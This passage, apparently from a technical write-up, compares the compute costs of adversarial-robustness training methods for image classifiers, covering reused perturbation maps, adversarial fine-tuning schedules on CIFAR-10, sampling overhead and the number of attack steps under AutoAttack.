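Reusing a map also takes little compute, because each altered image needs one gradient of a small network instead of 20 steps through a large one. In the transfer test described earlier, the ResNet that had trained against the map lost 18 points of accuracy, while four other ResNets lost 39 to 56 points and four vision transformers lost 25 to 40. A reused map is therefore a fast first test for a new model. Nobody has shown that it works for training, and a network that trains against a fixed map could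 learn to resist little besides that map.

Fine-tuning reduces the number of adversarial updates. With 20 attack steps per update, the schedule in the CIFAR-10 comparison, which has 50 adversarial epochs out of 250, takes about a quarter of the computation of 250 adversarial epochs. Training only the last layer saves much less computation than one might expect, because an attack on the pixels still has to pass through the whole network. In Bai and colleagues' results, last-layer training was the best option for the two networks that had trained on generated images, but it made the original TRADES network less robust to the distributional attack.

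Their method also needs more computation as the dataset grows, because before each update it makes an estimate from a sample of a tenth of the training images. With 40,000 images, the estimate adds about a third to the computation for an update. With 20 million generated images, it would take about 180 times as much computation as the update itself, so they expect larger datasets to need a smaller sample.

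Fewer ascent steps can be enough if the map carries over from one stage of training to the next. Lowering the penalty in stages with 20 steps per update gave slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack than a fixed penalty with 50 steps, which reached 58.81%. By the formula at the start, going from 20 to 50 steps would more than double the training time of a per-sample search.
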